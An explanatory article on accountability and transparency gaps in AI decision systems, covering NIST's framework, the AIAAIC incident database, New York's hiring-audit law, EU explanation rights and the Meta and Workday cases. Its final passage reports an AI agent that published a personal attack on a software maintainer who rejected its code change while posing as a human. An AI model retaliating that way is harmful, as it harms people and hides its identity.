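# Accountability and transparency gaps in deployed AI systems

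## What accountability and transparency mean for an AI system

Accountability concerns who has to answer for what an AI system does to people, and transparency concerns what those people can find out about it. Employers, banks, insurers and public agencies use AI systems to help make decisions about individuals, and some of those decisions are wrong. For example, a job applicant might get a rejection email an hour after applying. Software may have scored the application and rejected it, using a cut-off that either the vendor or the employer chose, or a recruiter may have read the CV and preferred someone else. The email includes none of this information, so the applicant cannot tell whether there is a mistake to complain about, or whom to complain to.

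The vendor is the *developer*, the organisation that builds an AI model or system, or part of one. The employer is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. The applicant is the *affected person*, someone who bears the consequences of a system's output, whether or not they use the system or know about it. Other sources use similar terms. The EU's AI Act uses the terms "provider" and "deployer", and *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) calls the affected person the "AI subject". One organisation can be both developer and deployer, and several developers may each have built part of the same system.

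| Term | Meaning | In the applicant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | How much the people who deal with an AI system, or bear its effects, can find out about it and its outputs | The employer states that software screens applications, and for what |
| Explanation | An account of how a system reached one particular output | The employer says which facts lowered this applicant's score |
| Accountability | A relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences | A tribunal makes the employer defend its use of the software |
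| Liability | A legal duty to bear the cost of a harm | A court orders the employer or the vendor to pay for lost earnings |
| Recourse | A route by which an affected person can challenge an outcome and seek a remedy | The applicant can ask a person to review the rejection |
| Remedy | What puts the harm right for the affected person | A fresh assessment, or compensation |

Liability and accountability overlap, and some scholars treat liability as a sub-concept of accountability, as in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024). But one can occur without the other. For example, a vendor that settles a claim without admitting anything has paid money without explaining its actions to anyone.

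These definitions imply two kinds of failure, and the rejected applicant may well face both. A *transparency gap* exists when information that someone needs to detect, understand or challenge a harm is missing or inaccessible. An *accountability gap* exists when, in practice, nobody can make anyone answer for the harm.

### Accountability as a relationship

Much of the writing on AI accountability starts from a 2007 paper by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens described accountability as a relationship between an *actor*, whose conduct is at issue, and a *forum*, the body to which the actor owes an account. The forum might be a court, a regulator, a parliament or a board. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications of large language models, summarises the model in terms that translate into four steps. Suppose that the actor is the employer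 and the forum is an equality regulator:

1. **Inform.** The employer tells the regulator what it did and justifies it: which software it bought, what it told the software to look for, and why.
2. **Question.** The regulator asks for what is missing, such as rejection rates by age.
3. **Judge.** The regulator decides whether the conduct was acceptable.
4. **Impose consequences.** The regulator can fine the employer or order it to change its practice.

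Consequences must be possible, but they need not follow every time. An employer that the regulator questions and then clears has still given an account. The actor must also be a person or an organisation, because software cannot understand a consequence. *No One to Blame* (2026) uses this point to argue that AI can leave nobody to hold responsible.

Publishing information is only the first step in accountability. If the vendor posts a page about how its screening model works, the applicant can read it, but nobody has to answer follow-up questions, and nothing happens if the page is wrong. *When Artificial Intelligence Fails* (Rodrigues, Resseguier and Santiago, 2023) quotes the political scientist Daniel Naurin, who wrote in 2006 that being held accountable means "paying the price" for one's actions, which takes more than public exposure.

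Even a forum that can ask questions may be questioning the wrong party. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) divides accountability into responsibility, answerability and the possibility of sanctions, and considers an agency whose software serves goals that the software's designer chose. If the public can demand an answer from the agency but not from the designer, the public has answerability in form only. The same is true when an employer truthfully replies that a vendor's model gave a low score and that the employer does not know why.

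Accountability also depends on who sits in the forum. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose their material risks, including risks from AI, and can face liability for misstatements. But these disclosures are meant for investors, and a risk is "material" only if a reasonable investor would care about it. To see how this affects the reporting of harms to other people, Allmendinger and colleagues took 1,901 AI incidents for which the companies involved had filings from both before and after, and checked whether those filings mentioned the type of risk concerned. In half the cases they never did. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to democratic processes or to the information people rely on.

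Public disclosure can still lead to improvements on its own. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and in which AI developers narrowed the error gaps in their systems after an independent audit published them. This kind of disclosure can improve a hiring system for later applicants, but it doesn't help those the employer has already rejected.

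### The NIST characteristic

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as guidance for organisations that build or use AI. One part of it, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, including "accountable and transparent" (section 3.4). NIST's diagram shows this characteristic as a vertical box beside the others because it relates to all of them. NIST reasons that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether an opaque system has any of these faults.

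NIST writes in Section 3.4 that trustworthy AI depends on accountability and that "accountability presupposes transparency". It adds that transparency is often necessary for redress when an output is wrong or harmful. The relevant information ranges from design decisions and training data to the choices people made during and after deployment, including who made them, which the rejected applicant does not know.

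Transparency can also depend on accountability. A tribunal with the power to demand records can produce transparency where there was none, provided that the employer kept records. But the applicant first needs some sign that software was involved in order to bring a case.

NIST distinguishes transparency from explainability and interpretability, which it covers in section 3.5. Transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why", or what the output means to the person reading it. Suppose the software gave the applicant 41 points out of 100 and the employer had set the bar at 50. The "what" is the score, the bar and the absence of any human reader. The "how" is that the model compared the CV with those of past recruits and gave weight to unbroken employment. The "why" might be that a two-year gap in the CV lowered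 the score, because the system counts gaps as a sign that someone will leave early.

For affected persons, explainability and interpretability differ in practice. NIST suggests managing a lack of explainability by describing how systems function, and problems of interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction. An explanation as defined above, an account of one output, is therefore closer to NIST's interpretability. A vendor could publish an excellent general description of its model and still not explain the 41 points to the applicant.

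The framework offers affected people limited protection because it is voluntary and gives them no rights against an organisation that ignores it. NIST also asks that transparency measures take account of their cost to the organisation and of "the need to safeguard proprietary information", which a vendor might cite when refusing to disclose how it scores people. The framework's definition of transparency is narrow. It refers to people "interacting with" a system, but a tenant may never interact with the landlord's software that scores them from a credit file.

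NIST goes further in the Playbook, a companion set of suggested actions. There, in NIST's *Measure* chapter, item MEASURE 2.8 asks organisations to examine and document risks to transparency and accountability, and it has "decision subjects" expressly in view. The suggestions include:

- keeping histories and audit logs that reviewers can use to trace errors and bias;
- testing explanations on different audiences, including the people whom the decisions concern;
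- recording how much human oversight there is and how often staff override the system;
- counting reported errors and complaints, the time taken to respond and the type of response;
- documenting exceptions to policy, escalations, and "go" or "no-go" decisions by accountable parties;
- stating who is accountable at each stage and who maintains the system after launch.

An employer that did all this would have nearly everything the applicant needs, but most of these records are for the organisation's own use. NIST suggests that organisations "maintain and report" statistics on how they adjudicate disputes, without specifying who should receive them. Nothing in the item requires anyone to show a log to the person it concerns.

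In July 2026, NIST's website still carried the 2023 version of its AI Risk Management Framework, with a notice that a revision was in progress. NIST planned to update the accompanying Playbook only after the revised framework was released.

### The AIAAIC repository

Evidence comes from organisations' own records and also from *incident databases*, public collections of reported AI harms and controversies that their editors compile mostly from news reports. One of the larger ones is the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), which Charlie Pownall founded in June 2019. According to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* catalogue page, it began as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and grew into an open, public-interest resource, independent of government and industry.

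AIAAIC's editors find cases through news alerts, feeds and newsletters, and anyone can submit one through an online form. Rodrigues and colleagues describe six steps: detection, assessment, classification, summary, approval by the managing editor and publication. High-quality mainstream media, such as Reuters or the *Financial Times*, must have covered the case, and doubtful cases wait on a pending page. AIAAIC defines an "incident" as a sudden event that becomes public and causes or can lead to disruption, loss or crisis, and an "issue" as a publicly raised concern without evidence of an incident or a recognised harm. By September 2024 the repository held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

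Each entry in the AIAAIC repository has fields for the developer, the deployer, the country, the sector, the system's purpose and the trigger for media attention. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, also list separate fields called "Issue(s)" and "Transparency". Transparency has had its own field since at least 2022, when Turri and Dzombak, in *Why We Need to Know More*, recorded the labels as "Issue(s) – General" and "Issue(s) – Transparency". Accountability instead appears as one of the issues a case can concern. AIAAIC's submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, gives it as an example alongside transparency, privacy and surveillance. On the same form, AIAAIC expresses particular interest in cases where real or perceived opacity contributed to a controversy.

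*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) sets out nine top-level types of harm proposed by a working group that included Pownall. The types include physical, psychological and environmental harm, but accountability is not one of them.

The working group built its categories from externally reported events, an approach it calls "outside-in". NIST works from the inside, advising organisations on risks they can still manage. *Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025) argues that talk of risk lets companies deflect accountability for damage that has already happened. This criticism applies only partly to NIST, since MEASURE 2.8 covers complaints about systems already in use and NIST lists the AIAAIC repository among the Playbook's references. There is still good reason to use external reports, because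 companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in the study of securities filings.

The AIAAIC repository includes a case only after journalists have noticed it, and applicants who never learn that software rejected them cannot tell a journalist. The worst transparency gaps are therefore the least likely to appear. Coverage also leans towards the United States. Agarwal and Nene found in May 2024 that 46.9% of the repository's incidents were listed under that country alone. They also noted that it has no field for who suffered the harm, and that only premium members can see its harm data. Researchers can study individual entries, and some have used them to examine what companies and regulators did after an incident, but they cannot tell from the totals how often AI systems harm people. A Carnegie Mellon University (2026) presentation at a NIST workshop suggested a mandatory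 repository under federal oversight, which would collect validated, first-hand reports.

### Four questions for a system in use

Bovens's steps, NIST's records and AIAAIC's outside view suggest four questions to ask about any deployed system. A system can do well on one question but not on another. For example, an employer might disclose its screening software in every job advertisement and keep perfect logs, yet have no obligation to reply to a rejected applicant.

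1. **Was the person told?** The applicant needs to know that software assessed the application, and whose software it was. AIAAIC holds that everyone should know when a system is assessing them, as Influence's *Getting to grips with AI black boxes* (2021) reports. A sentence deep in a privacy policy hardly meets that standard.
2. **Can the decision be reconstructed?** Someone must have kept the data that went in, the version of the model, the score, the cut-off and any human override. A general description of the model is no substitute.
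3. **Must someone answer?** An identifiable organisation has to owe an account to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A complaints inbox that staff are free to ignore does not count.
4. **Can the outcome be put right?** Somebody needs the authority to reverse the decision or pay for the damage, and has to use it in time. If the employer has already filled the job, a corrected score is worth little without an interview for another post or compensation.

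## Finding out that a system was used and how it decided

To learn whether software took part in a decision and what it did, a rejected applicant needs four kinds of information that other people hold.

| Information | What it can prove | Who usually holds it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | That there is a system to ask about | The deployer | The deployer stays silent, or decides that the rule does not cover its software |
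| Explanation of the outcome | Which facts about the person mattered | The deployer, or the firm that calculated the score | The account is too general, or the firm calls it a trade secret |
| Documentation and logs | What the system did in this case | The deployer and the developer | Nobody kept the record, or nobody outside may see it |
| Outside testing | A pattern across many people | Auditors, researchers, journalists | Testers lack data, and a pattern does not settle one person's case |

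A system can be opaque because someone keeps it secret or because it is too complex to follow, and the two problems need different remedies. The employer's cut-off of 50 points is a single number, which the applicant would understand at once if a court ordered its release. But even the developer may not understand a model that weighs thousands of features of a CV, and publishing all of it would not make any one score clearer. In that case it helps more to change one fact in the CV and see how the score changes. Companies have a reason to present secrecy as complexity, since nobody can be blamed for difficult mathematics. But much of what the people in the following cases wanted to know could be explained in one sentence.

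### Notice: the Meta layoffs

Twenty-six Meta employees sued the company in federal court in California in July 2026 over layoffs of about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. They allege that Meta chose whom to dismiss using internal AI systems, records of keystrokes and activity, dashboards of how much each person used AI tools, and performance rankings that an algorithm helped produce (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*). All 26 had taken protected leave, many of them to care for a new child or because of illness. Someone on leave produces no keystrokes, so these measures would count against them even if nobody at Meta intended it. Meta replied that the claims "lack merit" and that people, not AI, made the decisions.

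Both accounts could be partly true. A manager who picks names from a ranked list makes a decision, but the ranking still shapes it. Finding out how much would require seeing the lists and what managers did with them, and Meta holds both. Judge William Orrick declined to block the dismissals. Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* (2026) quotes him on the obstacle the plaintiffs faced: they "were not in the rooms where it happened". His ruling doesn't settle whether Meta used AI in this way, but it shows how little an employee can prove at the start of a case, when an order to keep the job would help most.

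A lawsuit can bring out more evidence later, but these plaintiffs, like most US workers, are bound by an arbitration agreement. Arbitration is private and confidential, so what one employee discovers about a system may never reach the next person it scores. Legal experts told Reuters that such agreements, together with workers' ignorance of how their employers use AI, help explain why a widely predicted wave of lawsuits has not arrived.

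### New York City's test of mandatory notice

A duty to announce the software would spare workers the guesswork. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) imposes one for tools that score, classify or rank people for hiring or promotion, and it took practical effect in July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must:

- have an independent auditor test it for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity, no more than a year before using it;
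- post a summary of the results on its website;
- tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess;
- state, on its website or within 30 days of a written request, what data the tool collects, where they come from and how long the employer keeps them.

Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

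The city's rules narrow the duty to disclose to cases where the employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that gives the score and the recruiter's opinion equal weight therefore doesn't have to disclose the tool, and the employer itself assesses how much weight the score has.

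*Null Compliance* (2024) examined the result from a job seeker's perspective. In autumn 2023, 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The research team confirmed that 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (3%) had posted a notice, including 11 that had posted both.

These numbers don't show that the rest broke the law. An employer with nothing on its website might use no such tool, or might have decided that its tool was out of scope. It might also send its notices by email, which the students would have missed because they did not submit applications. Outsiders therefore can't tell an employer that has no duty from one that ignores its duty, a problem the study calls "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample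 also leaned towards firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not reflect warehouse or retail work, for example.

The documents that did exist were hard to find and use. Investigators often gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages, and none of the audit reports contained enough explanation to help someone decide whether to apply.

Enforcement did little to make up for this. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency in charge, relied on complaints, and candidates who receive no notice have little reason to complain. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the agency's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached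 the agency. The agency had also found only one problem in the audits posted by 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which included training its staff and asking companies to demonstrate their tools.

The agency now plans more forceful enforcement. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm counts algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated employment tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. With more investigators,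 the agency could catch employers that misread the definition, but it still could not reach tools that the definition leaves out.

New York City also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to a 2026 state audit covered in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city responded that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That is some progress, but readers still can't tell from the list whether agencies left any out.

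### Explanation: what a company must tell one person

Someone who knows that a system was involved can ask why the result went against them. The leading European Union case on this began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring firm, had calculated by automated means that the customer was not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court found that the firm had failed to explain the logic of its assessment. The firm still gave no adequate explanation and the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling, so the customer went back to court in Vienna. That court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in February 2025 (C-203/22).

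The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court held that a company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Sending the customer an algorithm, or an exhaustive account of every step, does not meet that standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. For the job applicant, this could mean being told that the same CV without the two-year gap would have scored 53 and passed. People can use such an explanation without understanding the whole model, however complex it is.

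The Court ruled separately on trade secrets. A company that believes the information contains them must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, so a company can dispute that it applies by pointing to a person who took a real part in the decision. Enforcing the right is also slow. This customer had already won in court once and still had not received an adequate explanation.

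Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly closes the first gap. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even when a person makes the final choice. Annex III of the Act lists the uses covered, which include recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. If a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This explanation may reveal less than one given under the GDPR, because a deployer could accurately describe a score's role without knowing how the vendor's model produced it.

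Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses in Annex III. The proposal did not change the date of Article 86, but it did cover the provisions that classify a system as high-risk. If those provisions were postponed, a deployer could argue that the right to an explanation does not yet cover any system.

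### Documentation and logs

A deployer can explain a past decision honestly only if it kept a record. General documentation covers how a developer built and tested a system, but only logs can show what happened in a particular case, such as an applicant's score. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so an applicant who first hears about the software after that may find that the logs have been deleted.

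Getting information about a system is a separate difficulty. New York's law lets a candidate ask about the type of data and the employer's retention policy, but gives no right to the candidate's own score. Courts can order companies to produce records in some product liability claims. Regulators have their own powers but still meet resistance. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analyzed 202 privacy and ethical incidents from the AIAAIC repository and found four in which developers refused to correct a system's false output and withheld details of its workings from government agencies.

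The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce, measures how much general documentation developers publish about foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The researchers give each developer one point for each of 100 indicators it meets, such as disclosing the sources of its training data. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

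Scores fell partly because the team revised the indicators and added companies it had not scored before. The low marks for use and effects still matter here, because a deployer that builds a screening tool on one of these models lacks whatever information the developer did not disclose. The index does not cover individual decisions.

### Outside testing

Testing can reveal patterns that no single person could notice, such as a tool passing over one group more often than another. New York City's audits use an *impact ratio*, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share of the group that it selects most often. In the city's worked example, the tool selects 42.0% of Black men and 52.2% of white men, a ratio of 0.806. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and calls for a closer look.

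Small gaps in the data can determine which side of that line a tool falls on. The tool in the city's example also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown, and the calculation leaves them out. If two of them were Black men whom the tool rejected, and nothing else changed, the ratio would drop below 0.8. The only ratio under the line in the example is 0.789, for Native American women, but it is based on 17 applicants, and the rules let an auditor omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

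The published audits are probably the more favorable ones. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that *Null Compliance* collected, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fail that rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The city's law sets no limit on how uneven a tool's results may be, so a bad audit brings no penalty in itself, but it could become evidence in a discrimination suit that costs far more than the fine for not publishing.

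An audit can also miss the harm in question. New York's tests cover only sex and race or ethnicity, so a tool that marked down people who had been on medical leave, as the Meta employees allege, could pass.

Most incidents that become public do so through people outside the organisations responsible. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* coded who first disclosed each of its 202 cases, most of them from 2023 and 2024, and some had more than one source:

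| Who disclosed the incident | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Victims and the general public | 76 | 38% |
| Media | 49 | 24% |
| Police, courts and regulators | 46 | 23% |
| Researchers and fact-checkers | 22 | 11% |
| Developers | 6 | 3% |
| Deployers | 4 | 2% |
| Whistleblowers | 3 | 1% |

Yet the study attributes a third of the incidents to developers, and more than a quarter to companies and public bodies that deployed AI. AIAAIC relies on press coverage, so it would miss faults that a company disclosed only to its customers or a regulator, and the true rate of self-disclosure is probably higher. The share for victims and the public, by contrast, may overstate how often affected people can detect a problem. The largest group of incidents, 78 of the 202, involved fake or non-consensual images, impersonation and similar content, which victims and bystanders can see for themselves,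 unlike a low score in a hiring system.

### Whether more disclosure leads to accountability

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that transparency often does not lead to accountability. Their objections include that transparency achieves little when nobody has the power to act on what it reveals, and that it can burden individuals with finding, reading and using information they are poorly placed to judge. An organisation can also bury important facts under unimportant ones, and people may see inside a system without understanding it, particularly if it keeps changing. Ananny and Crawford recommended examining the whole arrangement of people and machines rather than only the code.

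New York's experience supports much of this. Job seekers had to search for reports that they could not use, and the law gave them no right to sue an employer for failing to publish one. But the city tested a weak form of disclosure, because employers could decide that they were exempt and the agency seldom checked. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to publish their safety records, which suggests that disclosure can change conduct when the duty is hard to escape and someone with influence, in that case investors, reads the results.

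*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and co-authors, argues that publishing a system's source code does not make it accountable. Readers may not understand the code, publishing it may help people game the system, and it does not prove that the organisation ran that code in a given case. The paper proposes verifying the procedure instead. An agency would first fix its decision rule and publish a cryptographic commitment to it, which keeps the rule secret but prevents the agency from changing it later. With each decision, the agency would issue a mathematical proof that the committed rule, applied to that person's data, gives that result. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the rule or anyone else's data, and a court or regulator could inspect the rule if necessary.

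Sealing a rule in advance and proving that each decision followed it would expose an agency that changed the rule halfway through or made an exception for a friend, but it would not expose a bad rule. If an employer's sealed rule penalised gaps in a CV, every proof would be valid, including the proof for someone whose gap was maternity leave. False data would also go undetected, because the proof confirms only that the rule was applied correctly to whatever the file contained. Kroll and co-authors leave such questions to the bodies that oversee the system, but those bodies often act on complaints, which need some evidence to support them.

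A person seeking recourse therefore still needs some evidence of their own, though much less than the source code. The applicant would only need to know that software scored the CV, which facts it used and which of them made the difference. The Court of Justice asks for roughly the last two where the GDPR applies. The Meta employees would need to know their own scores and how months of leave affected them, which they could not learn from published code.

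## Establishing who must answer for the harm

Suppose the applicant does learn that software scored the CV and that the two-year gap pulled the score below the cut-off. The employer blames the vendor's software. The vendor replies that the employer chose the cut-off, and both point out that a recruiter could have overruled the score. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, identified four barriers to accountability that allow this kind of evasion in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, updated the list in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) and argued that machine learning has strengthened all four barriers.

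### Nissenbaum's four barriers

*Many hands* means that so many people contributed to a system that it is hard to say whose decision caused the harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use, says that two different companies built three of its features for screening job applicants and trained them on different data. Workday also says that each customer switches the features on and configures them. If such a feature marked down people with gaps in their CVs, the cause could be the training data, a default setting or one customer's configuration. Developers also often start from a general-purpose model that another company trained, which adds more people whose decisions could have caused the harm. Still, Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem.

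Developers can also excuse harm by treating *bugs* as inevitable. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because even a good statistical model makes mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If a hospital used it on 10,000 people, about 600 would get a wrong result, and the developer could say of each one that the system had performed as promised. But somebody decided that 94% was good enough to use on patients, and a regulator can ask them to defend that decision. The same applies to a company that excuses its chatbot's invented answers by saying that all chatbots sometimes invent things.

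Nissenbaum's third barrier is the *computer as scapegoat*, and she compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Northpointe developed COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as higher-risk almost twice as often as white people. Northpointe replied that its scores showed no bias on a different measure of fairness, and that the two measures conflict mathematically. They do conflict when reoffending rates differ between groups, but people still have to choose which one to satisfy.

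*Ownership without liability* means that companies keep the rights to their software and the profits from it but disclaim responsibility for what it does, often in their terms of service. Cooper and colleagues add a variant in which the company blames the user, and cite crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. They also see reason for optimism because many computer scientists came to expect developers to look for and correct discrimination by trained models, when they could have dismissed it as another unavoidable error.

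### One decision in a supply chain

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, use the term "AI supply chain" for the network of firms that contribute models, data and tools to a product. The applicant's rejection might have passed through four parties:

| Party | What it decided | What it probably knows about this rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How to train a general-purpose language model, and on what data | Nothing about the applicant, though it may know which version of the model was running |
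| Software vendor | How to turn the model's output into a score out of 100 | The scoring method, and perhaps the settings on that day |
| Employer | To buy the tool and set the bar at 50 | The CV, the score and the result |
| Recruiter | To follow the score | That the applicant got 41 |

Where the EU's rules on explanations apply, the employer usually has to explain the decision but has little of the evidence. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* notes that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, configuration or thresholds behind a particular result. Suppliers also update or replace their models, so a system that the employer tested in spring may behave differently by autumn. No one can work backwards from the score either, because many different CVs could earn 41 points.

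A lawsuit by rejected job applicants against Workday shows how hard it can be to collect the evidence even with a court's help. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a May 2026 ruling on what Workday had to hand over. The applicants wanted data about people who had applied to Workday's customers. The judge refused because the applicants had not shown that Workday had a legal right to obtain the data on demand. Yet some of the third parties they had subpoenaed were telling them to get the data from Workday.

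The judge also let Workday withhold the results of its bias tests. Workday had told the public that it ran such tests, but attorney-client privilege still covered the results because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises companies on such cases, recommend that other companies also have lawyers direct their bias tests. If companies follow that advice, more of the best evidence about hiring tools will be unavailable to applicants.

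### The human reviewer as a "moral crumple zone"

The recruiter is the easiest of the four parties to identify and may have had the least control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

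In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software never correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez was partly to blame, having looked repeatedly at a phone during the drive. But Uber had given Vasquez the job of watching a machine that seldom needed help, which people do badly. Crash investigators criticised both the driver and the company's safety practices.

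A company can also cite its human reviewers as evidence that software did not make the decision. The insurer UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit alleging that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny care that doctors had approved. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) reports the company's reply that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The strength of that defence depends on how much power the reviewers really had to disagree with the tool. In the applicant's case, relevant evidence would include whether the recruiter saw the CV or just the score, how long each decision took, and what happened to recruiters who often overruled the software.

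### Whether learning systems leave nobody responsible

So far, the difficulty has been finding the responsible person. Andreas Matthias made a more radical claim in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which is that for some machines there is no such person to find. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing enough to predict how it will behave.
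2. A learning machine changes its own behaviour through experience, in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict, even in principle.
3. So neither of them has enough control to be responsible for what the machine does as a result of its learning.

The machine cannot take responsibility either. Matthias thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines, and concluded that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close the gap. His argument best fits systems that keep learning while in use. Many hiring models stay fixed until the vendor replaces them, but their developers still can't predict how they will score every future CV, so much of the second premise applies to these models too.

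The usual reply is that the first premise requires too much foresight. A drug company cannot predict which patient will have a bad reaction, but it knows that some will, and it answers for how it tested the drug and what warnings it gave. Killoran and Park make this point using aviation and pharmaceuticals, where investigators can rarely trace every step that led to a harm but can still hold people responsible for their decisions about design, use and oversight. Likewise, somebody chose to build the hiring model, somebody chose to use it on real applicants, and both expected to profit.

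That reply works when somebody was careless, which is probably true in most of the cases here. It works less well when everyone took reasonable care and a learning system still did something that no sensible test would have revealed. Nobody then deserves blame, but a company may still owe compensation under *strict liability*, which applies to certain harms even when the company did nothing wrong. Cooper and colleagues favour this approach for harms to which many people contributed, because it moves the cost from the victims to those best placed to prevent the harm. However, it does not give victims an explanation, and a company may treat the payments as a cost of doing business.

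*No One to Blame* is the newest strong version of Matthias's claim. Its thesis is that some arrangements of people, institutions and AI systems make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort", because no one in them can take the role of the party that answers. The research had three stages:

- The researchers searched the academic literature in March 2026, found 472 results and analysed 15 papers in depth.
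- They reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals, 13 of them technical, seven legal and seven from other fields that study how people and technology interact. They arrived at 20 conditions, including responsibility spread across companies, an opaque system, and an actor that no court can punish.
- They turned each condition into a question and applied all 20 to OpenClaw, open-source software for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

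They found 17 of the 20 conditions in OpenClaw, using three public sources. One source described an agent that had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a human-seeming identity with its own blog, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

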